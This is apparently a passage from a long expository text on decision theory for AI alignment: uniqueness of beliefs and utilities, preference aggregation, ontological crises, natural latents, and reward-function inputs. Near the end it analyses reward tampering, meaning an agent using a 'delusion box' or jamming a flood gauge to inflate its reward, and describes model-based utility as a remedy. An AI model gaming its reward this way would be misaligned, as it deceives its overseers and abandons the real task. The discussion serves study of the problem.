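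But suppose a forecaster announces probabilities of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4 for A, B and C, and both designers adopt them. With U, the desirability of "A or B" is (0.4 × 1 − 0.2 × 1)/0.6, or 0.33, which is better than C. With U′, it is (0.4 × 2/3 − 0.2 × 2)/0.6, or −0.22, which is worse than C. If an AI could choose between a risky crop that makes "A or B" true and a safe one that makes C true, the designers would now give it opposite instructions.

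This is because the forecast is good news under P, where it raises the probability of a good harvest from 0.3 to 0.4, but bad news under P′, where it lowers that probability from 0.45 to 0.4 and makes a failure more likely.

The farmer's preferences alone therefore don't determine what she would want if she had the forecaster's beliefs. But if we know how likely the forecaster's evidence was under each possibility, we can work out from her preferences what she would want after seeing that evidence. Much of an AI world model's advantage over a person's may come from evidence like this. But a model can also differ because it started from different assumptions, and then there may be no list of evidence to pass on.

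The same difficulty arises if we try to infer an AI's "true" utility from its preferences and use it to predict what a successor with a better world model would do. More preference data would not help, because Bolker's theorem already assumes a complete and consistent ranking of infinitely many propositions. A later section discusses a related ambiguity in rewards inferred from behavior.

### Utilities without limits

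The ranking does fix the probabilities when desirability has no upper or lower limit. The new probabilities are positive only if cU + 1 is positive for every proposition. If c is 0.5, this condition fails for any proposition with a desirability of −2 or less, and if c is −0.01, it fails for any with a desirability of 100 or more. Without limits in either direction, every value of c except 0 violates the condition for some proposition. P is therefore unique, and so is U, apart from the choice of its zero and unit.

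Utility limits that are far apart nearly fix the probabilities. Suppose we add two very improbable events to the farmer's algebra, equally likely, one worth 100 and the other −100, and take their probability from the ordinary harvest. Then c must be between −0.01 and 0.01, so the probability of a good harvest must be between 0.297 and 0.303. We can therefore learn a lot about an agent's beliefs on everyday matters from its extreme hopes and fears.

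A utility that is unlimited in only one direction doesn't have this effect. Suppose the desirability of a harvest has no upper limit but always stays above −2. With c = 0.5, a desirability of 100 becomes 1.96 and a desirability of a million becomes just under 2, a ceiling that no harvest can reach. The ranking is the same, so an objective with no upper limit and one with a ceiling can represent the same preferences, as long as the probabilities change too. Broome infers that an unlimited utility need not mean that anything is extremely desirable.

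Bolker's representation is not always as close to unique as it is in the two-sided case. London and Mohseni describe it as unique apart from the zero and unit of U and a rescaling of P, but the farmer's table is a counterexample.

It is hard to rely on unlimited utilities as a remedy, because nobody has explained in simple terms what the preferences that produce them are like. An agent with such preferences can't have a best or a worst proposition, but Broome points out that this is also true of some agents whose utilities have limits. Jeffrey gave an exact condition for utilities to be unlimited, but Broome finds it hard to interpret, and a designer would struggle to tell whether a real person's preferences satisfied it.

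### Asking which is more likely

A more direct remedy is to ask the farmer what she believes. If she says that a good harvest and a failed one are equally likely, then 0.3(1 + c) = 0.3(1 − c), so c is 0 and P and U are the right description. Any true judgment that two propositions are equally likely determines c, provided one is more desirable than the other. A weaker judgment narrows the range of c. If she says only that an ordinary harvest is more likely than a good one, c must be less than 1/3, which rules out P′.

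Joyce took this approach in 1999, with a theorem that starts from two rankings of propositions, one by preference and one by how confident the agent is that they are true. The confidence ranking must obey its own axioms. For example, if neither A nor B can be true together with C, then A is at least as likely as B exactly when "A or C" is at least as likely as "B or C". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, adding conditions of this kind to Bolker's gives a single probability, and a desirability that is unique apart from the choice of zero and unit.

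Elliott's *The Qualitative Grounds of Quantitative Confidence* proves a finite theorem that also starts from both rankings, though its agent ranks Savage's acts instead of propositions. Elliott imposes almost no axioms on the confidence ranking. He links the two rankings mainly by requiring the agent to prefer staking a prize on the event it is more confident in. The proof first finds the utilities, using an event the agent considers as likely as not. It then finds the probabilities from the rates at which the agent would trade utility in one state for utility in another. If the agent would give up one unit of utility in state 1 for three units in state 3, and no less, state 1 must be three times as likely as state 3.

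Elliott uses the theorem to show that confidence comparisons alone can be too little to determine an agent's probabilities. Suppose one agent assigns three states probabilities of 3/6, 2/6 and 1/6, and another assigns them 4/8, 3/8 and 1/8. Both agents rank all the events in the same order of likelihood, but their preferences differ. The first is indifferent between one unit of utility in state 1 and three units in state 3, while the second prefers the one unit in state 1.

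Elliott's result also depends on restrictive assumptions. The utilities of the outcomes must be equally spaced, and the probability of each state must be a whole-number multiple of some smallest probability. Elliott doesn't claim that real agents meet these conditions, or that they should. Elliott aims to show that confidence and preference can together fix ratios of probability that confidence comparisons alone leave open.

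In practice, this remedy requires a designer to trust the answers, which Savage wanted to avoid. With an AI, the designer would also need a reason to think that the probabilities it states are the ones that guide its choices.

### Adding conditionals

Bradley keeps preference as the only starting point but has the agent rank conditional propositions too, such as "if the harvest is good, the price of grain is high". When the tautology has desirability 0, the value of "if A then B" in Bradley's theory is

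P(A) × (U(A and B) − U(A))

The conditional "if A, then B" makes a difference only if A is true, in which case it replaces the average value of A with the value of A and B together. Since the formula for the conditional's value includes P(A), preferences between conditionals and ordinary propositions carry information about probability.

Suppose a good harvest is worth 1.5 to the farmer if the price of grain is high and 0.5 if it is low, and the two prices are equally likely under P. Under P and U, the conditional about the price is worth 0.3 × (1.5 − 1) = 0.15. Under P′ and U′, it is worth 0.45 × (0.857 − 0.667), or about 0.086. We can compare the conditional with an ordinary proposition that has a desirability of 0.12 under U and therefore 0.113 under U′. The farmer prefers the conditional if P and U are right, and the ordinary proposition if P′ and U′ are right. We can therefore use this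 one preference to tell which pair is right, which we could not do using only her preferences among ordinary propositions.

With these additions, Bradley proves that the probability is unique and that the desirability is unique up to its scale. But the theory needs several new assumptions. It takes the probability of "if A then B" to be the probability of B given A. David Lewis and others showed that this leads to contradictions if conditionals obey the ordinary logic of "and", "or" and "not", so Bradley gives up that logic for conditionals. The theory also has an independence axiom, a version of the sure-thing principle, which Jeffrey did not need.

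The proof also requires that for any two propositions, some further condition would make one as good as the other. For the farmer, some accompanying good fortune would have to make a failed harvest exactly as welcome as a good one. Bradley concedes that this assumption is strong, but thinks it makes the proof easier without distorting the result.

In return, Bradley does not have to assume, as Savage does, that anything has the same value in every state. His axioms also rely less on expected utility for their justification than Bolker's impartiality or Savage's P4. But he accepts that an agent's choices reveal its attitudes to conditionals only indirectly, so an observer who can watch the farmer but not question her gains little from the larger algebra.

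### Should preferences determine beliefs?

Economists have traditionally regarded preferences as the only attitude that behavior reveals directly, and have distrusted claims about what people believe or want that go beyond them. They therefore consider it a serious defect of Jeffrey's theory that we cannot tell from a rational person's complete preferences even which of two events she thinks more likely. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that this helps explain why the theory has attracted so little interest in economics.

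Joyce replies that Jeffrey's theory gets this right, because reasonable conditions on preferences shouldn't be expected to settle what someone believes. In his view, Savage obtains a unique probability only by making his conditions too strong. Broome reports a similar explanation from Bolker and Jeffrey. In other theories, agents also rank impossible gambles, such as one in which a coin controls the weather, and these extra preferences fix the probabilities.

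Meacham and Weisberg take the objection further, arguing that representation theorems cannot tell us what degrees of belief and utilities are. In support of this, *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* considers an agent whose preferences fit only one probability under the expected utility rule, and shows that other measures of belief produce the same preferences under other rules. For instance, we could multiply all of the agent's probabilities by ten and use a rule that compensates.

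Elliott distinguishes *constructivists*, who think that probabilities only summarize preferences, from *realists*, who think that they measure a separate state of mind that helps to cause preferences. A constructivist can say that P and P′ don't really conflict, because there is no further fact about the farmer that would make either one wrong. This position is consistent, but it doesn't help the two designers. They took the utility function from the summary and combined it with someone else's beliefs, and their AI has to plant one crop or the other. Anyone who wants to separate values from beliefs in this way needs to be a realist about the difference and find evidence for it outside the preference ranking.

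### Adding up several people's preferences

An AI that manages a gate for a whole valley has to combine the preferences of many people. The economist John Harsanyi proved a result about this in 1955. Suppose that each person's preferences and the ranking for society as a whole all fit expected utility theory. Suppose also that the social ranking is *Paretian*, which means that two options rank equally if everyone is indifferent between them, and one ranks higher if somebody prefers it and nobody prefers the other. Then we can choose utility scales so that the social utility of every option is the sum of the individual utilities.

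Harsanyi assumed that everyone knows the same objective probabilities. Later proofs in frameworks like Savage's apply when people have their own probabilities, and show that no social ranking can meet the conditions unless those probabilities agree.

Broome found that in Jeffrey's framework the result can fail even when everyone does agree. We can put one of his counterexamples in terms of a farmer, a miller and four kinds of weather that both consider equally likely.

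| | Farmer's value | Miller's value | Probability for both | Social probability | Social value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | −1 | −1 | 1/4 | 1/4 | −1 |
| Cool | −1 | 1 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 0 |
| Warm | 1 | 1 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1 |
| Wet | 1 | −1 | 1/4 | 3/8 | 0 |

If a proposition is worth f to the farmer and m to the miller, its social value is 2(f + m)/(4 + f − m). This rises whenever f or m rises, so the social ranking is Paretian. It also satisfies Bolker's axioms.

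Yet the social value is not a sum of individual values on any permitted scale. Broome proves this algebraically, by showing that no permitted scales make the values of six particular propositions add up. He also states, without proving it, that a sum is possible only if permitted transformations can make all the probabilities agree, and here they can't. Dry and cool weather are equally good for the farmer, so every permitted description of her preferences gives them equal probabilities, and the same is true of warm and wet. For the miller, dry and wet must be equally likely, and so must cool and warm. The farmer and the miller can therefore agree only if each kind of weather has probability 1/4. But cool weather has a social value of 0, the same as the tautology, so its social probability is 1/8 in every permitted description.

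To rule out such cases, Broome needs two further assumptions. First, everyone's utility has no upper or lower limit, which fixes all the probabilities. Second, for each person and each proposition, there is some proposition that she considers just as good and that everyone else considers as good as the tautology. Broome regards this second assumption as implausible. Nearly everyone ranks nuclear war close to the bottom, and the assumption requires a proposition that one person considers equally bad and everyone else considers neutral. In a second counterexample, where utilities are unlimited but the two people's preferences are too closely connected, no social ranking that meets the conditions can be represented by a sum of their utilities.

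Broome had expected the opposite result, because Jeffrey's framework allows more utility functions and so gives more chances of finding a set in which individual utilities add up to social utility. He suspects that Harsanyi's theorem may hold in other frameworks only because they require people and society to rank causally impossible gambles, and he sees this as a reason to be cautious about the theorem.

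He is more confident in a version of the theorem about what is good for people rather than what they prefer. Comparing how good uncertain prospects are for different people already requires one set of probabilities for everyone, and the theorem then needs only a weak assumption about how people's interests differ. A designer who wanted to add up what is good for the farmer and the miller in this way would have to choose those probabilities first.

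## Goals when the description of the world changes

The farmer, the miller and the gate's AI may disagree about how likely heavy rain is, but they all describe the valley in the same terms. An AI that learns may start using different terms. Its *ontology* is the set of objects, properties and distinctions it uses to describe the world, and a utility function assigns values only to things in a particular ontology. If the AI adopts a better theory that leaves those things out, it can no longer use the function to decide what to do.

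Peter de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, imagines an agent that knows classical physics and has the goal of keeping a region of space at a certain temperature, which it calculates from the movement of atoms. Atoms are not clearly defined objects in quantum physics, and if the agent adopts a quantum model, that model may not include them at all. De Blanc calls this problem an *ontological crisis*. A goal defined over the agent's sensor readings would still be defined after the change, but he rejects this solution because the readings are only a proxy for what the builders want.

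### Translating a utility function between two models

De Blanc's method applies to models with a finite number of hidden states. Each model gives the probability of moving from one state to another after each action, and the probability of each sensor reading in each state. The old and new models share the same actions and readings but have different states. A translation φ gives, for each new state s, a probability for each old state t. The value of the new state is then an average of the old values:

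U_new(s) = Σ φ(t | s) U_old(t)

To choose φ, de Blanc also looks for a second translation, from old states to new ones. We can test the pair by translating a new state into the old model, predicting the result of an action there, and translating that result back. The answer should be close to the new model's direct prediction. The same test should work in the other direction, and the two models should predict similar sensor readings. De Blanc adds up the mismatches, using a standard measure of the difference between probability distributions, and chooses the pair of translations with the smallest total.

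In de Blanc's example, an agent thinks it is in a corridor of four squares and wants to stand at the right end. It can move left or right, and can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or somewhere in between. It then discovers that the corridor has five squares. The table shows the best translation his program found, with the values that follow from the goal in his example and from another goal, standing on the third of the four squares.

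| New square | Matching old square | Value if the goal was the right end | Value if the goal was the third square |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 (0.503) or 3 (0.496) | 0 | 0.496 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The agent should therefore go to the new right end. De Blanc admits that someone might, at a stretch, choose the fourth square instead. In the old model, "the right end" and "three steps from the left end" were the same place, so the original utility function could not distinguish between them. The method selects the right end because the agent can see when it is there.

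Translating a state into the other model and back returns each of the four old squares to itself with a probability of at least 0.85, which fits De Blanc's observation that the round trip nearly recovers the original state. But the new middle square returns to itself with a probability of only 0.276, because the old model has no similar square.

The search started from random translations and often stopped at different ones, which were better than any similar translation but not the best overall. The table gives the best of ten runs. A more thorough search would reduce this problem, but it would not help if two translations were equally good. Suppose the agent's goal is for a coin in a sealed box to show heads. It can turn the box over but can't look inside. Two translations match the old "heads" to opposite sides of the coin in the new model. They fit equally well because the method uses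 only the models' structure and ignores the names of states, but they give the agent opposite goals.

De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and too slow for large models. It also doesn't cover agents whose sensors change, or models with time steps of different lengths.

### Demski's case against utility over worlds

In *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* (2020), Abram Demski questions the assumption that values belong to the states of a physical model. He calls the view he opposes *reductive utility* and divides it into three premises.

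The first is that worlds are physical. A world is a complete arrangement of some basic stuff, such as quarks or vibrating strings. Statements about the basic stuff are logically independent of one another, and together they determine everything else. An agent's beliefs are about which of these worlds is real.

According to the second premise, utility is a function of worlds. An agent can then care about things it will never observe. But once the physical facts are settled, nothing about value remains uncertain, so the agent has no further moral facts to discover. If the agent cares about beauty or consciousness, its utility function also has to identify them in an arrangement of quarks, and a new theory of fundamental physics would require a new way of identifying them.

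The third premise is that the utility function is computable, meaning that a program can read a description of a world and, in a finite number of steps, output the world's utility to within any margin of error we choose. This seems natural, because an agent has to use its utility function to make decisions.

Demski shows that the third premise excludes some simple preferences. Suppose an agent gets 10 if it ever presses a certain button and −10 if it never does. We can write a history as an endless string of digits, with a 1 for each day it presses the button and a 0 for every other day. A program that computes the utility to within 1 would have to print about −10 for the string of zeros after reading some finite number of digits, say a thousand. But it would then also print about −10 for a history in which the agent first presses the button on day 1,001, which is worth 10. So no program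 can compute this utility function.

The agent can still calculate what to expect. Suppose it starts with a probability of 1/2 that it will never press the button, 1/4 that it will press it on day 1, 1/8 on day 2, and so on. Each day without a press makes it less likely that the agent will ever press the button:

| Days without a press | Probability of ever pressing | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
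| 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 1 | 1/3 | −3.3 |
| 2 | 1/5 | −6 |
| 3 | 1/9 | −7.8 |

Each line requires a little arithmetic and no knowledge of the infinite future. Pressing the button is worth 10, so the agent presses it immediately.

Demski concludes that expectations can be the starting point, as they are in the Jeffrey-Bolker framework. An agent's values for propositions such as "I press the button today" must be consistent with one another, but the agent need not derive them from the values of complete worlds, which an atomless algebra doesn't contain. Propositions about tables and chairs have the same standing as propositions about quarks, because the agent infers both from its experience.

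Demski prefers a version based on *logical induction*, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. An agent using it can revise its expectations in any way that does not make the agent too easy to exploit through bets. This requirement is weak enough that, if each day's delay brings a small benefit, the agent could put off pressing the button forever while always expecting to press it eventually. Demski considers this an unsolved alignment problem because the system's designers might strongly object.

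He later admitted that the essay had merged several points. Uncomputable utilities seem less strange when beliefs and utilities both apply directly to propositions, but someone could also drop the third premise and keep a utility function over worlds. Another option is to use Savage's framework with only two outcomes, "pressed at some time" and "never pressed". The utility function is then trivial, and the uncomputable step is in the act, which has to assign one of these outcomes to every infinite history.

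### Kosoy's objections

Vanessa Kosoy, who also works on the theory of AI alignment, agrees in a review of Demski's essay that ontological crises are a real problem, but she thinks the Jeffrey-Bolker framework offers at most a hint of a solution. A full solution would specify the language in which an agent builds its propositions and explain how observations change their desirability. It would also need theorems showing that the resulting theory can guide an agent's choices. Demski seems to expect logical induction to supply all this, but Kosoy thinks he has not shown that it does.

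The Jeffrey-Bolker framework has a rule for updating on propositions already in the agent's algebra. But an agent that knows only classical physics has no propositions about wave functions. Bolker's axioms take the algebra as given, so they don't determine how desirable these propositions are once they are added, or whether "the atoms are moving slowly" still belongs in the algebra.

Kosoy also doubts that anyone needs uncomputable utility functions. She would rather understand the simplest cases thoroughly before generalizing, and thinks that researchers don't yet understand even agents with computable utilities. Some ordinary goals, such as "the village never floods", have the same form as the button, but we can often replace such a goal with a computable one. Suppose pressing the button for the first time on day n is worth 20 × 0.99ⁿ − 10, and never pressing it is still worth −10. A program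 that has read 528 days without a press can print −10, and it will be wrong by less than 0.1 whatever happens later. This replacement changes the goal, because the new agent prefers to press the button sooner, while the original didn't mind waiting.

Her other objection is that expectations may be uncomputable too. Suppose someone chooses a program by tossing coins, and a machine presses the button on day n if the program halts after n steps. We can easily calculate the probability of any finite sequence of days. But the probability that the machine ever presses the button is the probability that a random program halts, known as Chaitin's constant, which no algorithm can compute.

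For example, suppose that programs with a total probability of 0.3 halt within a million steps. Relying on the machine is worth at least 0.3 × 10 − 0.7 × 10 = −4. If the agent could get 0 for certain instead, it should rely on the machine only if the total probability of the programs that ever halt is above 0.5. Running the programs for longer can confirm that this total is above 0.5, but it can never confirm that the total is below 0.5, because a program that has not halted yet may still halt. Demski says that logical induction doesn't guarantee correct beliefs about questions like this. His table therefore depends on a convenient choice of probabilities, though an agent could still act on an estimate.

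Finally, Kosoy argues that we can deal with ontological crises without giving up utility functions.

### Assigning value to computations

Her alternative builds on *infra-Bayesianism*, which she describes in episode 14 of the podcast AXRP (2022) as a theory of learning for agents that can't assume the true environment is among their hypotheses. An AI that is part of the world can never assume this, since it can't contain a complete description of something larger than itself. An infra-Bayesian agent uses a set of probability distributions instead of one, and judges each act by its lowest expected value across the set. If the gate's AI thinks the probability of heavy rain could be anything from 0.3 to 0.7, the lowest expected value is 4.6 for opening the gate and 3 for closing it, so it opens the gate.

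Kosoy and Appel apply this to agents whose physical theories may change in *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2021). Each theory has its own set of physical states, so no single utility function over physical states can work for all of them. They consider giving every theory a translation into one fixed set of states that matter, as de Blanc does, but find that this makes absurd theories too plausible. For example, a theory might include a law that doubles a constant of physics if every paperclip is red. This law would be very complicated to state in the language of basic physics. But a theory that comes with a translation already has a way to pick out paperclips, so the law adds little to its length, and an agent that favors simple theories will assign the theory too much probability.

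They solve this by assigning value to the computations that the universe runs. An agent can then apply the same utility function to any theory that implies something about which computations run.

The agent starts with joint beliefs about the physical world and about what programs would output. A procedure called the *bridge transform* works out which programs the universe runs by checking whether anything physical depends on their output. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025) uses 7 × 9 as an example. If somebody enters it into a working calculator, the display depends on the answer, so the universe runs the computation, but if the physical world would be the same whatever the answer was, the universe doesn't run it.

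There are also intermediate cases. Suppose a lamp is lit with probability 0.9 if a program outputs 1 and 0.2 if it outputs 0. The difference is 0.7, so the agent can assign a probability of at most 0.3 to the program not running. The transform needs sets of distributions, because with a single distribution it would count almost every program as running.

Suppose an AI's goal is to make diamonds. Its designer chooses a theory, such as classical chemistry, in which "diamond" has a definition, and assigns values to histories described by that theory. A history counts as real if the universe runs the computation that simulates it. If the AI later adopts quantum physics, it keeps the same utility function and works out whether a quantum universe would run the classical computation. Kosoy and Appel say that there is no single right choice of defining theory, and they leave open what to do if that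 theory involves chance.

The original version has an odd restriction, the *monotonicity principle*, which requires that running more computations never makes things worse. Suppose an agent cares only about being in a red room or a green room. It could experience neither room, only the red one, only the green one, or both through separate copies. The principle requires the agent to rank "neither" no higher than any other case and "both" no lower. The agent therefore can't prefer experiencing neither room to experiencing only the red one, even if the red room is a torture chamber.

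This follows from how the bridge transform treats uncertainty. It can establish that the universe runs a program, but never that it doesn't, because a closer look at the world might reveal the program running somewhere. The agent also judges by the worst case. If the red room were worse than nothing, the agent would have to treat a world that seemed to contain neither room as if it might contain the red room, so it would count that world as just as bad as one with the red room.

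Under this principle, the destruction of the universe is always the worst outcome. People can easily imagine worse ones, and Kosoy and Appel admit that human preferences seem to violate the principle. They suggest that people may not be perfect physicalists, that the theory may be wrong, or that we should accept its conclusions. They expect the practical harm to be small, because an AI would go wrong mainly when choosing between the destruction of the universe and something worse.

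*Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* removes the restriction with a new bridge transform, which lets an agent conclude that a program is not running. The change loses a useful property of the old transform, which ensured that an agent making its beliefs more precise never had to consider new possibilities about which computations the universe runs. An agent that knows nothing now concludes that physics doesn't depend on a computation at all, and may have to reverse this when it learns more. Kosoy and Appel had expected any such change to interfere with learning. There is still no proof that an agent of either type learns well, which the 2025 post calls the theory's biggest gap.

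### Values that depend on a person's own model

A designer who wants diamonds can choose a theory that defines them, but if the goal is to give people what they value, the definitions are in people's own models of the world. John Wentworth's *The Pointers Problem* (2020) starts from the observation that people mostly value *latent variables* in those models, which are things they infer but don't observe directly, such as trees, cars and the happiness of others. They care about the things themselves, not just their own estimates of them. Someone whose friend disappeared ten years ago wants the friend to be living happily, even if she will never find out.

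But a latent variable may not correspond to anything in the world. Wentworth asks what an AI should do for a person who wants ghosts to be happy if there are no ghosts. More often, it is unclear what the variable corresponds to. Suppose the farmers below the reservoir want to keep their soil from getting "tired", while the AI's model of the valley has variables for salt, nitrogen and compaction. The AI will predict harvests badly if it uses the farmers' model, but its own model has no variable for what they asked it to protect. The *pointers problem* is Wentworth's name for the task of finding what such a variable corresponds to in the world or in another model.

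The AI can't avoid the problem by asking people to rank pictures of possible worlds. They would rank a world with a hidden genocide equal to one without it if the pictures looked the same. If some pictures came from news reports of mass graves, the AI might learn only that people dislike seeing mass graves in the news. Asking people to rank the AI's actions works no better if they can't predict the results, or if the actions don't fit into their model of the world, as genetic engineering wouldn't have fit into a premodern one. Observing a person's behavior doesn't show how much she values the happiness of strangers she can't affect, because none of her choices depend on it.

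Wentworth thinks many latent variables match something real. For example, examining one tree tells us a lot about other trees, so even an alien with a very different model could discover the pattern.

### When a concept is sure to translate

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, turn this idea into a theorem. Two agents, Alice and Bob, observe two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, and explain them with different latent variables. Alice wants to be sure that Bob's variable determines hers, whatever variable he uses. The theorem involves three conditions:

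- **Agreement.** Alice and Bob give the same probabilities to every combination of X₁ and X₂.
- **Mediation.** In each agent's model, X₁ and X₂ are independent once we know the latent variable, which therefore explains everything they have in common.
- **Redundancy.** X₁ alone is enough to work out Alice's variable, and so is X₂.

A variable that satisfies mediation and redundancy is a *natural latent*. Given agreement and mediation, Alice has her guarantee if and only if her variable also satisfies redundancy.

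The first half of the proof assumes redundancy, which means that X₁ and X₂ each determine the value of Alice's variable. In Bob's model, X₁ and X₂ can share information only through his variable, so his variable must also determine Alice's. For the converse, Bob could use X₁ as his latent variable, since X₁ and X₂ are independent given X₁. Alice's variable must then be a function of X₁. Bob could equally use X₂, so Alice's variable must also be a function of X₂.

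The temperature of a gas in equilibrium is approximately a natural latent. We can estimate it from any fairly large portion of the gas, and once we know it, the details of distant portions are nearly independent of each other. Any later theory that makes the same predictions about those portions, and explains what they have in common, must therefore contain the temperature in some form. This means de Blanc's agent can keep its goal even if a new theory no longer treats atoms as basic objects.

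A reservoir's water level can fail the test. Suppose the level is equally likely to be high or low, and two gauges, X₁ and X₂, are each right 90% of the time, with independent errors. The level satisfies mediation, but neither gauge alone determines it. Bob could therefore use "what the first gauge reads" as his latent variable, and the true level would not be a function of it. If X₁ and X₂ are each a set of 15 such gauges, the majority in each set is wrong only about once in 30,000 readings, so the level comes very close to being a natural latent.

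The theorem covers such approximate cases. In Wentworth and Lorell's example, someone tosses a coin of unknown bias in two batches of 1,000 and notes whether heads or tails is more common in each. Given the second batch, the average uncertainty about the majority in the first is only 0.058 bits, where one bit is the uncertainty about a fair toss. The theorem then implies that the coin's bias determines the majority to within about 0.12 bits.

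The guarantee applies only when natural latents exist and the agents already agree on how to divide what they observe into parts. The agents must also make the same predictions about those parts, but the pointers problem is hardest when a person's model predicts badly. Even when a translation must exist, someone still has to find it. The theorem is also about prediction, so it doesn't imply that the things people value are natural latents. Temperature is one, but "tired soil" may refer to several loosely related problems, and the happiness of ghosts has no observable effects.

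### What propositions carry over

An agent that ranks propositions can keep "the room is at 20 degrees", with its old desirability, when it learns quantum physics and adds propositions about quantum states to its algebra. Suppose it cares only about a set of old propositions t₁, t₂ and so on, exactly one of which is true. By Jeffrey's formula, the desirability of a new proposition s is then the average of the old desirabilities, weighted by the probability of each tᵢ given s. This is the same calculation as de Blanc's, with ordinary conditional probabilities in place of φ. The translation between the old and new descriptions becomes part of the agent's beliefs, so the agent can be unsure of it and correct it with evidence, for example by comparing thermometers with other instruments. In Savage's framework, a designer can keep the old outcomes and put the new physics into the states. The translation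 is then part of each act, because an act has to specify an outcome for every new state.

Jeffrey's formula needs those conditional probabilities as inputs, and his theory doesn't supply them. The formula also fails if the new theory contradicts the old propositions. Once the agent in the corridor is certain that there are five squares, "I am on the second of four squares" has probability zero and is no longer in its ranking. De Blanc's 0.503 measures how closely the new middle square resembles the old second square. It isn't the probability of the old proposition, which stays at zero whatever further evidence the agent gets.

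Translating between a person and an AI remains a separate problem, because each has its own algebra of propositions. Jeffrey's axioms apply to each ranking on its own and don't determine which proposition in the AI's algebra, if any, corresponds to the farmers' "tired soil".

But a person's ranking of propositions can cover the case where her theory is wrong. If someone who believes in ghosts has any doubt about them, she can already rank "there are no ghosts, and the graveyard is well kept" against "there are no ghosts, and the graveyard is now a car park". The AI could use that ranking to decide what to do for her if it becomes certain that there are no ghosts. A classical physicist could not have prepared for quantum mechanics in this way, because he had no propositions about it to rank.

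## What a reward function takes as its input

De Blanc rejected goals defined over sensor readings, but many AI systems learn from such signals. In *reinforcement learning*, a learner repeatedly acts, observes what happens and receives a number called the reward. It tries to find a *policy*, a rule for choosing acts, with a high expected total reward. Later rewards usually count for less. With a discount factor of 0.9, for example, a reward of 10 adds 9 to the total if it comes one step later and 8.1 if two steps later.

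The *reward function* is the rule that produces these numbers. It assigns the same number to any two situations that give it the same input, so a designer who chooses the input also decides which differences between situations can affect the reward.

### From a single reading to a whole history

Most of the theory uses a *Markov decision process*, where the environment is in one state at each step, and that state and the learner's act determine how likely each next state is. Unlike Savage's states, these *environment states* change over time, and the learner can influence them. Suppose the gate's environment state includes the water level, the condition of the fields and whether the gauge works. The table shows what the reward at a single step can and can't distinguish.

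| Input | Can distinguish | Can't distinguish |
|---|---|---|
| Observation (the gauge reading) | a low reading from a high one | dry fields from a blocked gauge |
| Environment state | dry fields from flooded ones | fields that never flooded from fields that have dried out |
| Environment state and act | moving the gate from leaving it alone | an hour that ends in a flood from one that doesn't |
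| Transition (environment state, act and next state) | an hour in which a flood starts from a dry hour | a first flood from a tenth |
| Whole history | a decade without floods from a decade with one | events that the history doesn't record |

A history of the AI's acts and gauge readings is a better input than a single reading because it shows whether the AI jammed the gauge, though it doesn't directly show whether silt has blocked it.

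How a designer divides the possibilities into environment states also affects what the AI values. Aronowitz (2024), in *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities*, argues that the values of people and animals lie partly in how they divide up the possibilities. If a designer leaves the fields out of the environment state, the AI will be indifferent to them whatever rewards the designer chooses.

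Whole histories are the most flexible input, but there are too many of them to learn about one by one. A gauge with two possible readings, checked every hour, has almost 17 million possible histories in a day. A *reward machine* avoids this by storing only the parts of the history that the reward depends on. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines* (2026), a robot in an office earns rewards of 1, 2 and 10 for three tasks, but only if it does them in the right order, so the machine only has to store how many tasks are finished. For farmers who want ten years without a flood, the machine could count the years since the last flood. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) explains that adding this memory to the environment state makes the reward an ordinary step reward again, so standard learning methods work.

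### Utility over the inferred world

*Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2011) discusses a thought experiment in which a *delusion box* lets an agent rewrite its own observations. An agent whose reward is part of what it observes can use the box to show itself the maximum reward of 1 at every step. Suppose the agent assigns probability p to the box existing and expects an average reward of 0.8 without using it. Its expected reward is then at least p if it uses the box and at most 0.8p + (1 − p) if it doesn't. Using the box is better when p is above 5/6, and the agent can become almost certain that the box exists by exploring.

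Hibbard's solution is to compute utility in two steps. The agent first infers a model of its environment from its past acts and observations, and then assigns values to what the model describes, including things it can't observe:

u(h) = Σ P(z | h, q) u_q(h, z)

Here h is the history, q is the model that best explains it, z is a possible sequence of hidden states in the model, and u_q is the utility of the history and hidden states together. Hibbard's later book *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) points out that the input is formally still a history, because the agent infers the model from the history.

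Suppose the reservoir stays at a safe level on 70% of days, each worth 1. On the other days it rises, and if the gauge works, the AI opens the gate in time, which is worth 0.6. A flood is worth 0. With a working gauge, the average day is worth 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.88. If the AI jams the gauge at a safe mark, a reward based on the gauge's readings rises to 1. But under Hibbard's formula, jamming lowers the expected value, because the AI can no longer tell when to open the gate. If it leaves the gate closed, it expects only 0.7.

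In one of Hibbard's own examples, the agent scores a point whenever it matches a hidden variable, which it can predict from two variables it observes. It could overwrite both observations, but it doesn't, because its predictions would then get worse until they were no better than a coin toss. Hibbard argues from examples like this and doesn't prove a general result. He also notes that in a deterministic environment, an agent with a perfect model no longer needs to observe anything, so this argument gives it no reason to avoid the box.

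Model-based utility also depends heavily on the world model. The designer has to write the goal before the agent has learned the model, so the goal starts as a description, such as "John Smith is healthy", and an algorithm must match it to something in the model. If nothing matches, the agent fails or keeps learning in case a match appears. Choosing the right match is Wentworth's pointers problem. The model must also be accurate. In his web page *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard imagines mistaking a pistol for a hair dryer and shooting himself while trying to dry his hair.

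In *Learning What to Value*, Dewey (2011) proposes agents that also learn the utility function. The designer specifies only what counts as evidence about it, and the agent weights each candidate function by its probability. Suppose the gate's AI thinks there is a 70% chance that the farmers care most about dry fields and a 30% chance that they care most about stored water. If opening the gate is worth 8 in the first case and 2 in the second, its expected value is 6.2. This agent needs a model of where its evidence comes from as well as a model of the valley. If complaints from farmers count as evidence, it has to be able to recognize a forged complaint.

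### Rewards and values in the two frameworks

In Savage's terms, a learner's outcomes are whole histories, and a policy is an act, because it leads to one history for each way the environment might respond. The utility of a history has a special form:

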